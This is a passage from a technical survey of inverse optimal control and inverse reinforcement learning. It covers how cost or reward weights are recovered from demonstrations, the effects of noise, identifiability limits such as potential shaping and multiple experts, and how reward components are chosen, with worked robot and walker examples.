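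Jin and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the dynamics, a new observation never lowers the rank. If the list of components includes every one that matters, the rank never exceeds r + n − 1. A rank of r + n therefore means that no weights fit, and suggests that a component is missing. If the rank stays below r + n − 1, either the observer needs more data or several sets of weights explain the whole trajectory equally well.

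Measurement noise makes almost any matrix look full-rank, so in practice the algorithm uses a less strict test than exact rank. It compares the matrix's two smallest singular values, which measure how close the matrix is to losing rank, and keeps adding observations until the second-smallest is, say, 100 times the smallest.

A test of the idea used a simple linear system with three components and 100 time steps. An ordinary residual fit that started at the first step needed about 25 steps to find the weights, and one that started at the third needed about 60. A fit that started much later settled on wrong weights, one of them negative. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps from every starting point.

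On a simulated two-joint arm, its average weight error stayed below 0.2 per cent at three noise levels. The algorithm needed more data as noise increased, using on average 65 of the 2,000 time steps at the lowest level and 289 at the highest. At the middle level, adding four irrelevant components increased the number of steps needed from 101 to 414, and the error to 0.3 per cent. But the highest noise level was only 0.001, or about 0.06 degrees for an angle in radians.

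### Planning again for each set of weights

*Bilevel* inverse optimal control goes back to using a planner. An outer loop proposes weights, an inner loop plans the best trajectory for them, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to bring the plan closer to the recording:

minimise over w: ‖τ*(w) − τ_recorded‖²

For the robot that starts 11 metres from the charger, equal weights produce a plan that leaves it 4.4 and then 2.2 metres away, further than the recorded 3 and 1. With w₂ = 3w₁, the distances are 2.3 and 0.6, which are too short. The search ends at w₂ = 2w₁, the same answer that the slopes gave directly. For an arm or a walking body, each trial requires solving a hard planning problem.

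Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, keep the bilevel goal but remove the inner loop. Their solver searches over the weights, the multipliers and an estimated trajectory together. It minimises the distance between the estimated and recorded trajectories while requiring the estimated one to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly.

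| Method | What it minimises | What must be optimal | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual fit | Violation of the KKT conditions | Nothing | None |
| Bilevel | Distance from the recording | The planned trajectory | For every candidate set of weights |
| Single-level | Distance from the recording | The estimated trajectory, by the KKT conditions | Once, to get a starting point |

A residual fit puts the recorded trajectory, including its noise, directly into the optimality equations. The other two methods assume that the recording lies near an optimal trajectory and look for that trajectory. Colombel developed an intermediate approach that finds the trajectory nearest the recording for which J z = 0 has a nonzero solution, then takes the weights from that solution. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the calculation is slow and requires describing each movement by a low-degree polynomial.

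Unlike planning, the single-level method could return a trajectory that satisfies the KKT conditions but is far from optimal. These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, because the slope of the cost function is also zero at a maximum or a saddle point. Bečanović and colleagues did not see this failure in their simulations, but they warn that it might occur in more complicated problems. They also left out inequality constraints such as joint limits, arguing that people rarely move near their limits in ordinary tasks.

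### What measurement noise does

Residual fits are fragile because differentiating recorded motion amplifies measurement error. Torque depends on acceleration, which an observer usually gets by differentiating recorded angles twice. If the samples are 0.01 seconds apart and each angle has a random error of 0.1 degrees, the calculated acceleration has an error of about 2,400 degrees per second squared. The peak acceleration of a smooth 90-degree reach lasting 1.2 seconds is only about 360 degrees per second squared. Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, requires a third differentiation, which amplifies the error further. Smoothing the data reduces the error, but it also changes the movement whose optimality the observer is trying to check.

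In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), Colombel, Daney and Charpillet tested residual fits in simulations where they knew the true weights, varying the noise, the model and the experimental conditions. Bečanović and colleagues report that, in these tests, noise of 0.1 degrees caused large errors in both the weights and the trajectories. They conclude that nobody should use the method in its current form on human movement. They add that, despite the method's popularity, researchers have rarely put the fitted weights back into a planner to check whether it reproduces the person's movement.

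Their own test used a simulated arm with two joints that reached for a point in 1.2 seconds. The cost had five components: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They planned one trajectory with known weights and added noise to each joint separately at 11 levels, from 0.1 to 10 degrees, which gave 121 combinations. They then used the single-level method to recover the weights from each combination. The error in the weights was large for only a few combinations. The error in the recovered trajectory grew steadily with the noise, and its median was 2.4 degrees.

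The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for the bilevel method. Part of that gap may arise because the bilevel algorithm's outer loop searched without derivatives, though Bečanović and colleagues note that these can be calculated for the bilevel method too. The accuracy results show only robustness to noise, because they come from a single movement and the fitting procedure had the correct model of the arm and the correct list of components.

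In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) used a simulated walker with a torso, two thighs and two shanks to test a method that plans repeatedly. The cost function had three components, for hip torque, knee torque and the rate of change of torque. The method generated random variations of one demonstrated step and adjusted each until it was physically possible. Then, much like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it alternated between fitting weights and planning a new alternative, for up to 25 rounds. With perfect data, the average error in the weights was under 1 per cent.

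Rebula and colleagues then tested the method under four disturbances: noise equal to 5 per cent of each signal's amplitude, a wrong leg mass, a wrong walking speed, and three irrelevant cost components. Of the four, noise caused the smallest error in the weights but the largest error in the trajectory. The two results are consistent because no physically possible step can reproduce random jitter. They suspect that requiring movements to be physically possible smoothed out the noise before it could affect the weights.

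### Why more data doesn't cure the residual fit

Averaging over many demonstrations would seem an obvious remedy for noise, but a residual fit can stay wrong however many there are. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the charger with one move left. With w₂ = 2w₁, its best move is 2 metres. It attempts this many times and misses by a random error e that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The move is −2 + e and the remaining distance is 1 + e. Fixing w₁ at 1, the average squared residual is

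(w₂ − 2)² + σ²(1 + w₂)²

This is smallest at w₂ = (2 − σ²)/(1 + σ²). If σ is half a metre, the fit gives 1.4 instead of 2, even with a million attempts. The noise term grows with w₂, so the fit can reduce the residual by shrinking it. The answer also depends on how the observer fixes the scale. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 happens to give the right ratio here, but it wouldn't if both moves of the original example were noisy.

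*Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, the residual fit does not return the true weights in expectation, and that it tends toward weights of zero when no rule fixes their scale.

Menner and Zeilinger address this by modelling the noise. They assume that the agent plans an optimal sequence of actions and carries it out with random errors, and they choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. If the errors are independent and equally large at every step, these are the weights whose optimal sequence is closest to the recording in squared distance, as in the bilevel method. In the one-move example, the average of many attempts is 2 metres, which gives w₂ = 2. A fuller version also estimates the starting state, in case the agent or the observer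 misjudged it. They prove that this version returns the true weights in expectation and doesn't favour any particular scale.

Constraints cause a further problem. Suppose a motor runs at its limit of 1 and the recording shows 0.98. A residual fit treats the limit as having no influence, sets its multiplier to zero, and has to fit the motor's behaviour with the weights alone. Menner and Zeilinger's algorithm tries different combinations of limits that might have been in force. It saves time by discarding any limit that is too unlikely to have been in force, given the recording.

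They compared the methods on a linear and a nonlinear system, each with four cost components and a limit on the input, and ran 1,000 trials at each combination of noise levels. The residual fit's error grew fastest as the noise increased. Estimating the starting state as well gave the most accurate results, but took a median of 3.07 seconds on the linear system, compared with 1.19 for the simpler likelihood method and 0.148 for the residual fit. They measured error as the difference between the actions planned under the learned weights and under the true ones, so the simulations test only the resulting behaviour and not the weights themselves, which are the subject of the proof.

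Later work tries to fix weaknesses in the KKT approach itself. *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2024) accounts for noise in the coefficients of the equations as well as in their right-hand side. For linear systems with quadratic components, linear constraints and zero-mean noise, it proves that the estimates converge to the true weights as the number of demonstrations grows. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) replaces hard limits with penalties, so the fit no longer depends on the recorded trajectory touching exactly the right limits.

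### Good trajectories from wrong weights

In the two-joint arm experiment, some noise levels gave a trajectory close to the true one but weights far from the true ones. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated components, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Suppose raising the velocity weight by 1 moves the elbow's planned path by 2.0 degrees, and raising the jerk weight by 1 moves it by 1.9 degrees in the same direction. An observer who overestimates one weight by 1 and underestimates the other by 1 changes the path by only 0.1 degrees. If the recording has one degree of noise, the wrong pair of weights may fit it slightly better than the true pair. Bečanović and colleagues describe this as overfitting and plan to use more than one demonstration.

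A close match to the movement is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right. The walking study shows this more strongly, because its test with irrelevant components used a recording without noise. Rebula and colleagues added terms for torso angle, step length and foot height that had played no part in producing the step. The weight errors were the worst of all their tests, and irrelevant terms received substantial weight when the three true weights were equal. Yet the planned step was about ten times closer to the demonstration than in the other disturbed tests. The search had passed through weights close to the true ones but moved on because a combination of irrelevant terms fitted slightly better.

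They expect the same problem with any two components that are physically related. Force is roughly proportional to acceleration, so the rate of change of torque is roughly proportional to jerk, and it is hard to tell from a single step which of the two a person is minimising. They suggest choosing components that affect the movement in clearly different ways, designing experiments to distinguish components whose effects are similar, and penalising the number of components used.

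With human data, nobody knows the true weights, and the fit is often poor. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) reused recordings of 15 people reaching for a vertical bar from five starting postures. An earlier bilevel study had fitted fixed weights to these recordings and concluded that joint energy was a major component, but its predicted joint angles were off by 15.4 degrees on average. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that with errors that large, many different combinations of components fit about equally badly, so the data may not support the conclusion about energy. Their own fit matches joint velocities as well as angles, which they believe rules out some of the combinations that angles alone would allow.

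## Which weights the data can determine

Collecting more demonstrations reduces the effect of noise, but it can't determine two weights separately if the robot's options always trade them off at the same rate. Suppose someone closes route C in the puddle room. As before, the seven runs on B and the two on A then determine only the difference between the maximum-entropy weights, w₂ − w₁ = 0.626. Every pair of weights with this difference fits the data perfectly, so more runs would only make the estimate of the difference more precise.

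The table lists three of these pairs. The middle columns give the probability that the robot takes the dry route in the two other rooms introduced earlier, and the last column gives the part of route A's penalty that comes from puddles.

| w₁ | w₂ | 4 dry steps, or 3 steps with 1 puddle | 6 dry steps, or 4 steps with 1 puddle | Puddles' share of A's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.626 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
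| 0.693 | 1.320 | 65% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 2.626 | 65% | 20% | 40% |

All three pairs give the same result for the room where one extra step avoids one puddle, but they give different results for the other room and divide the penalty on route A differently.

Reopening route C adds the comparison between A and C, which fixes w₁ at 0.693.

An observer can compare trajectories in this way with any number of components. Take one trajectory as a reference and subtract its component totals from those of every other available trajectory. Each subtraction gives one row of a matrix D, and the weights satisfy

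D w = (the logarithm of each trajectory's probability relative to the reference)

The data determine all K weights if and only if D has rank K, that is, K linearly independent rows. With A as the reference, B's row is (−2, 2) and C's is (−1, 0), so the rank is 2. Without C the rank is 1, and adding any number of routes with the same rate of exchange between steps and puddles as A and B would not raise it.

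D also shows which new choices the observer can predict. Comparing four dry steps with three steps and a puddle gives the row (−1, 1), which is half of B's row, so the observer can predict that choice without knowing either weight. Comparing six dry steps with four steps and a puddle gives (−2, 1), which is not a multiple of B's row, so the observer cannot predict that choice this way.

These equations depend on the robot sometimes taking a worse route, since a robot that always took the best route would give only inequalities. Noisy preferences between trajectories give equations of the same form as noisy demonstrations if the odds of preferring one trajectory over another rise exponentially with its advantage in return.

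### Four changes that can leave behaviour the same

Here ψ is any function of the state, and u is a list of changes to the weights.

| Change | Formula | Harmless when |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | r becomes c·r, with c > 0 | The observer only wants the best policy |
| Constant shift | r becomes r + c | Episodes never end, or all have the same length |
| Potential shaping | r becomes r + γψ(s′) − ψ(s) | Episodes never end, or end where ψ is zero |
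| Offsetting weights | w becomes w + u, where u·Φ(τ) is the same for every available τ | New choices keep the same relation between the components |

The scale of maximum-entropy weights measures how consistently the robot picks the better route, so two robots' weights are comparable in size only if the robots are equally consistent. Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans requires further assumptions.

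Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change which route is best in the puddle room, because the routes have different lengths. The effect is the same as lowering w₁ by c. If w₁ is 1, a bonus of 2 per step would make the robot prefer long routes. If every trajectory lasted exactly 100 steps, the same bonus would add 200 points to each and leave their ranking unchanged.

Shaping cancels when we add up a trajectory because each state's ψ is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only terms for the first and last states. Charging for a puddle when the robot steps out of it, as in the earlier example, is shaping with ψ equal to w₂ in puddles and zero elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, but their result needs a reward that depends on the next state. If the observer has a reward r(s, a) for each state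 and action, the shaping term contains an average over next states, calculated with the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the term no longer cancels and leaves a bonus or penalty.

Weights can offset each other when component totals vary together. Suppose the observer adds energy use as a third component, and the robot's motor uses one unit of energy per step and three more per puddle step. Raising the energy weight by 1, lowering w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 3 leaves every return unchanged. This does no harm until an engineer fits a motor that uses less energy in puddles, because the weight changes then no longer cancel.

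### What one complete policy leaves open

Now suppose the observer has no list of components and wants a separate reward for each action in each state. The observer also knows the policy exactly. Cao and colleagues work out which rewards are consistent with it. Solving the causal-entropy equations for the reward, with discounting, gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities, but not the state values V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V of the state, the formula gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal and V gives the state values. The last two terms are potential shaping with ψ = −V, so the rewards for which the policy is optimal differ only by shaping.

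Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns.

The freedom matters because it mixes present rewards with future ones. Suppose a robot in a corridor can stay, for a reward of p, or walk, for a reward of d, to a charger where it collects q one step later. Either way, the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of walking are d + 0.9q − p. If the robot walks 67 per cent of the time, this sum is 0.7. Walking may have a lower immediate reward than staying but lead to a valuable charger, with d − p = −2 and q = 3. Or walking could have the higher immediate reward and the charger none, with d − p = 0.7 and q = 0. If someone unplugs the charger, the robot will walk only 12 per cent of the time in the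 first case, but still 67 per cent in the second.

Adopting a convention can give a single answer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for fixing the potential, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood is the same for all shaped versions of a reward, and uses a normalisation to select one of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses priors on the reward's sparsity and rank. A convention can still select the wrong answer, as setting q to zero in the corridor would if the robot's true reward favoured the charger.

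### Adding a second environment or discount factor

Suppose another robot has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, and walks 38 per cent of the time. Its log-odds of walking are −0.5, so the observer has two equations:

d + 0.9q − p = 0.7

d + 0.5q − p = −0.5

Subtracting gives 0.4q = 1.2, so q = 3 and d − p = −2. Since q is positive, the robots find the charger rewarding. Changing the environment also works. If the charger fails half the time, a robot with γ = 0.9 walks 34 per cent of the time, which again gives q = 3. The separate values of d and p remain unknown, because each robot passes through the corridor once and a bonus it receives there regardless of its action can't affect its choice.

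Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Two agents with the same reward but different known discount factors or transition probabilities determine that reward up to a constant, provided that their environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a calculation. Let P¹ₐ and P²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

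[ I − γ₁P¹ₐ , I − γ₂P²ₐ ]

and stack the blocks on top of each other. The result has 2n columns, one for each state's unknown value in each environment. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, and the missing 1 is the constant shift. With three experts, the observer adds rows that compare the first expert with the third, and the required rank is 3n − 1.

If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. It stacks the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and the resulting matrix must have rank n − 1. The actions therefore have to differ enough in the states they lead to.

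Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. On a grid with 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray at different rates, and also from two with different discount factors.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix look full-rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.028. Cao and colleagues add that even a reward that passes the rank test may be very sensitive to estimation error if the second-smallest singular value is small compared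 with the largest.

No number of experts is enough to determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. A robot rewarded for windy days gets that reward wherever it goes, so its choices don't reveal it. But the observer may not need to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid whose 400 states included the wind direction. Four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, were enough to train an optimal policy for other distributions, although the reward remained undetermined. The condition for such a transfer is that observing an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

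One agent's behavior is sometimes enough to determine the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, any preference between two actions must come from the states they lead to. Call two states linked if the agent can choose between them from a common starting point. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic moves, one policy then determines the reward up to a constant if these links connect all the states. A known deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time. On the last step, the agent considers only the immediate reward and any known final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Changes in its policy as the deadline approaches therefore help separate immediate rewards from future ones.

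### When a short list of components helps

An observer with a few components has much less freedom to fill. Shaping can affect the weights only if some combination of the components is itself a shaping term:

Σₖ uₖφₖ(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′)

Most short lists contain no such combination. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a company that decides how much to invest. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes independently of the company's decisions. With two companies that faced different amounts of random variation in productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for an unrestricted reward. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. With three columns added for the weights, the matrix had its full rank of 803, and the true weights of 1, 1 and −1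 were recovered exactly. Even the ambiguity from adding a constant to the reward disappeared, because no combination of the three components has the same value everywhere.

A component that measures progress acts as a shaping reward. Suppose the components for the puddle room include the reduction in distance to the exit at each step. All three routes start at the same door and end at the same exit, so their total progress is equal, and the weight on progress could be anything. (With discounting, the totals are exactly equal only if the component also discounts the distance after the step.) The same is true of net height gained on hill walks between the same two points. The weight on progress won't affect the choice between routes to the exit, but it will matter if the robot is free to stop halfway.

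A long list of components can also leave the weights undetermined. If the list has a separate component for every action in every state, the weights are the unrestricted rewards, and the data again can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. With a short list, the data can determine the right weights only if the true reward is a combination of the listed components.

### How quickly the weights converge

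Even when the data determine every weight in principle, some weights may take far more runs to estimate than others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) relates this to the curvature of the loss that maximum-entropy fitting minimises. The faster the fit worsens as the weights move in some direction, the more precisely the data determine the weights along it. Directions in which the fit doesn't change are called flat, and the data can't determine the weights along them. The paper proves that the flat directions are exactly those that change the reward by shaping, apart from changes that affect only situations the agent never reaches. Its main results assume there are no flat directions.

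When outcomes are certain and every run starts in the same place, the curvature matrix H is the covariance matrix of the component totals. For the 7–2–1 split, the variance is 0.65 for steps and 0.84 for puddle steps, and their covariance is −0.70. The curvature is 1.45 in the steepest direction and only 0.04 in the shallowest, where both weights rise together. Standard large-sample theory then gives these approximate standard errors:

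| Runs | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ − w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The estimate w₁ = 0.693 from ten runs is therefore of little use on its own. It comes from comparing two runs on A with one on C, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2. The estimate of the difference between the weights is about three times as precise.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, once there are enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the error itself by a factor of about three. Their squared error is (ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w), where ŵ is the estimate, so mistakes in shallow directions count for little. In the puddle room it averages about 2/n. The ordinary sum of the two squared errors, which is the more relevant measure for someone who needs the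 weights themselves, averages 26.6/n.

The paper also proves that no method can improve on the 1/n rate when outcomes are certain and the model is correct. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, the estimates converge at the same rate to the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the demonstrator wants. When outcomes are random, matching averages may need more data than maximising the likelihood of the actions for the same accuracy, but that likelihood can have local maxima that are not the global maximum. It is still unknown whether one algorithm can be both efficient with data and practical to compute. The paper contains no experiments.

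### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with the behaviour, and it may be large without causing trouble. Skalse and colleagues argued that ambiguity matters only relative to how the reward is used. Two rewards are equivalent for a given use if they lead to the same result, and the data are sufficient for that use if all the feasible rewards are equivalent. With route C closed, the runs on A and B are enough to choose the better of those two routes, but not to work out how much of A's penalty comes from puddles.

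In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that this test gives only a yes or a no, when a small disagreement between feasible rewards may be tolerable. They define a loss L(r, x), the cost of giving answer x if the true reward is r, and choose the answer whose largest possible loss is smallest:

minimise over x: max over feasible r of L(r, x)

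Suppose the observer has only the runs on A and B and wants to know how much the robot prefers six dry steps to four steps with a puddle. The difference in return is w₂ − 2w₁, which equals 0.626 − w₁. If w₁ lies between 0 and 2, the difference lies between −1.374 and 0.626. The worst-case rule gives the midpoint, −0.374, which is off by at most 1, whereas the estimate from an arbitrary feasible pair of weights could be off by 2. The limits on w₁ are the observer's own assumption, and without an upper limit the error could be arbitrarily large.

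Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this calculation for the difference in return between two policies. It accepts demonstrations as well as preferences between trajectories or policies. In a small simulation, a person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm received six pieces of feedback of these mixed types. The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred. An observer who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would not know this.

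An alternative is to average over the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider worst-case planning too cautious and often hard to compute. But they show that a uniform prior over rewards, the usual starting point for an average, makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They replace it with a uniform prior over a different bounded set, chosen so that every policy the model allows is equally probable in the original environment. The average of the feasible rewards in that set, which they call the centroid, then has a simple formula. For the causal-entropy model, up to scale and a constant, it is

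r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with V set to zero in every state. The prior is symmetric about zero in the state values, so they average to zero. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator, the centroid in each visited state is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the other actions.

The centroid is easy to estimate from demonstrations alone. If the model of the demonstrator is correct, the best policy for the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for the true reward. In a new environment, the centroid mostly rewards repeating the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10-by-10 grid by reversing the direction of each movement action. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, even though those actions now moved the agent the opposite way.

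That makes the centroid a poor guide when an action no longer serves its purpose. In the corridor, it rewards walking more than staying, so a robot that plans with it keeps walking after someone unplugs the charger. An observer who can still collect data would do better to watch the demonstrating robot with the charger unplugged, to learn whether its reward comes from the charger or from walking.

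## Where the components come from

Most of the methods above start from components that someone has already chosen, which limits what the methods can find. If the observer in the puddle room had listed only the number of steps, the runs on route B would have looked like a preference for longer routes. Observers get components in four main ways, each of which makes different assumptions.

| Source of the components | What the observer supplies | What the observer takes for granted |
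|---|---|---|
| A list written by hand | The components | Nothing important is missing |
| Task modules | The states and rewarded places of each task | The values of separate tasks add up |
| A task plus a remainder | The kinds of reward the task may have | The task explains as much of the behaviour as it can |
| A language model | Demonstrations, and other trajectories to contrast with them | The contrast brings out what the demonstrator wanted |

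### Writing the list by hand

Researchers chose the 22 road components in the taxi study and the 37 cost terms for the robot arm from their own knowledge of the task. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe a procedure for people without that knowledge. The designer lists everything the task should achieve, asks why each item matters until no new objectives come up, and then picks something measurable for each objective. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, so trip duration can stand for them. Driving safely becomes avoiding collisions, which Shi and Knox measure by peak acceleration or jerk.

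Lists made this way usually overlap, so the next step is to draw a graph showing which variables cause which. A variable counts as covered if it is on the final list, or if the list covers all of its causes. Given a cost for measuring each variable, a standard network algorithm finds the cheapest list that covers everything.

In the puddle room, only steps and puddle steps use energy, so the procedure can drop the energy component and avoid the problem of offsetting weights. But the engineer who later fits a more efficient motor then has no energy weight to work with.

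A cause can also be a poor substitute for its effect in a weighted sum. Driving a kilometre takes 100 seconds at 10 metres per second, 67 seconds at 15 and 50 seconds at 20. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time, so no weight on speed can replace a weight on time. Shi and Knox fit their weights to preferences between invented trajectories rather than to demonstrations, and they report no experiments.

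### One value function per component

When the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of each action. Let Q_k^π(s, a) be the expected discounted total of component k if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Then

Q^π(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ Q_k^π(s, a)

These are the component totals from earlier, counted from one action onwards. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the formula to debug agents whose rewards they already know. The agents learn one value function per component. The researchers also measure each component's *influence*, which is how much removing it would change the agent's choice of action. A component can supply much of the value but have little influence if the agent would receive about the same amount whatever it did. In one run of a simulated walking robot, the reward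 for moving forward had the most influence except at two moments. At one of them, the robot was close to falling into a pit and the penalty for falling had the most influence.

The formula holds only if every Q_k^π describes the same policy. Suppose a robot can enter a hall and collect a charge worth 10 or a parcel worth 10, but not both. It can instead enter a side room with a charge worth 12. If each component's value assumes that the robot will go for that component's prize, the hall appears to be worth 20, so the robot goes there and gets only 10. Under the single policy of always taking the charge, the hall's values are 10 and 0, which total 10, so the robot correctly chooses the side room.

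### Walking as three tasks

Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, use component values to avoid replanning for every set of weights. They divide walking along a pavement into following the path, avoiding obstacles and reaching targets. Each task, or *module*, has its own small set of states, such as an obstacle's distance and direction, and the observer knows which states are rewarded.

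The observer works out each module's values once, for a reward of 1. Multiplying a module's reward by w multiplies all its values by w, so the total value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ Q_k(sₖ, a)

where sₖ is the part of the situation that module k can see. Only the three weights remain to be fitted, and they must sum to 1. As in Ramachandran and Amir's model, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. Each module has 121 states, which makes 363 in all, whereas a single model of every combination would need about 1.77 million.

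Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method on a simulated walker, trying all combinations of weights in steps of 0.1 and running each 100 times. The typical error in the estimated weights was about 0.1, and the largest was 0.3. Adding a penalty that favours weights of zero brought the error below 0.15 for almost every combination. But they chose the strength of the penalty to minimise the error, which an observer can't do without knowing the true weights. The estimates were also far off when the pavement had fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles.

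A walker whose reward depended mostly on obstacles took very different paths from run to run, but the method recovered its weights. Averaging those paths would have hidden the fact that its goal stayed the same.

In these tests the observer had the same modules and value functions as the walker, so the results don't show that people plan this way. As evidence that they do, Rothkopf and Ballard cite an experiment by Gershman and colleagues in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each. A model with separate values for the two hands described their choices better than one without that division. Rothkopf and Ballard solved each module on its own, so the summed values can go wrong in the same way as in the hall. This error would be a fault in a robot's planner, but a model that includes it could accurately describe a person who makes the same mistake.

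In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the method to people walking in virtual reality and estimated discount factors as well as rewards. In a modular model, a target worth w that is n steps away adds wγⁿ to the value of heading towards it, so a walker may ignore a distant target because it is worth little or because the walker discounts heavily. A target two steps away adds about 0.81 both when w = 1 and γ = 0.9 and when w = 1.27 and γ = 0.8. At six steps, the first pair gives 0.53 and the second gives 0.33. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer therefore needs to see how people respond to targets at several distances.

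Zhang and colleagues report that the fitted model predicted navigation with high accuracy across people and tasks. An artificial agent with the same rewards and discount factors also reproduced human paths in environments not used for fitting. This is stronger evidence for the modular model than the simulations are, although a model with the wrong weights can still predict paths well.

### When modules compete for the same action

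A walker has one body, so the modules have to share each action. The probability of action a should therefore depend on the summed values:

P(a) = exp(η Σₖ wₖQₖ(a)) / Σ_b exp(η Σₖ wₖQₖ(b))

Here η measures how consistently the walker picks the better action. In their derivation, Rothkopf and Ballard replace this with a product of one probability per module:

Πₖ [ exp(η wₖQₖ(a)) / Σ_b exp(η wₖQₖ(b)) ]

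The two expressions differ only in their denominators. Multiplying out the second denominator produces terms that combine a left move for the target module with a right move for the obstacle module, but a walker can't move both ways at once. The product also treats the walker's actions as if each module alone had determined them.

The effect on the weights can be large. Suppose a walker can go left or right, and there is never anything on the right. Going left is worth 2 if there is a target there and −1 if there is an obstacle, so the true weights are 2 and 1. With η = 1, the walker behaves as follows:

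| On the left | Walker goes left |
|---|---|
| Target | 88% |
| Obstacle | 27% |
| Target and obstacle | 73% |

If the three situations are equally common, the correct formula recovers weights of 2 and 1, while the product gives 1.42 and 0. The obstacle's weight comes out at 0 because the walker goes left in 27 per cent of the cases with only an obstacle and in 73 per cent of those with both. These average 50 per cent, which makes the walker look indifferent to obstacles. Forcing the weights to have the right sum, as Rothkopf and Ballard do, reduces the error, but the obstacle's share of the total weight is still 16 per cent instead of 33.

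If targets and obstacles never appeared together, both formulas would give the right weights. This may be why the errors in the simulations stayed modest. The correct formula takes little extra computation because the observer has already computed the module values. Its likelihood also has no false peaks.

### A task and what is left over

Sometimes the observer knows roughly what the task was but not the restrictions on how to do it. A waiter carries a tray to a table, and also keeps it level. *Inverse constraint learning* infers such restrictions from demonstrations, and most of its methods need the task reward in advance. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, ask only for the features that the task reward may use. They write

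r = task reward + constraint reward

and fit both parts to demonstrations.

The demonstrations alone cannot settle the split. In the puddle room, the penalty for each step could belong to the task, to the constraint, or half to each, without changing the total. Jang and colleagues therefore make the task part as large as possible. They look for the task reward whose own policy is closest to the policy for the total reward, and whatever remains is the constraint. The quantity they maximise is

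(fit of the total reward to the demonstrations) − average over states of KL(π_task ‖ π_total)

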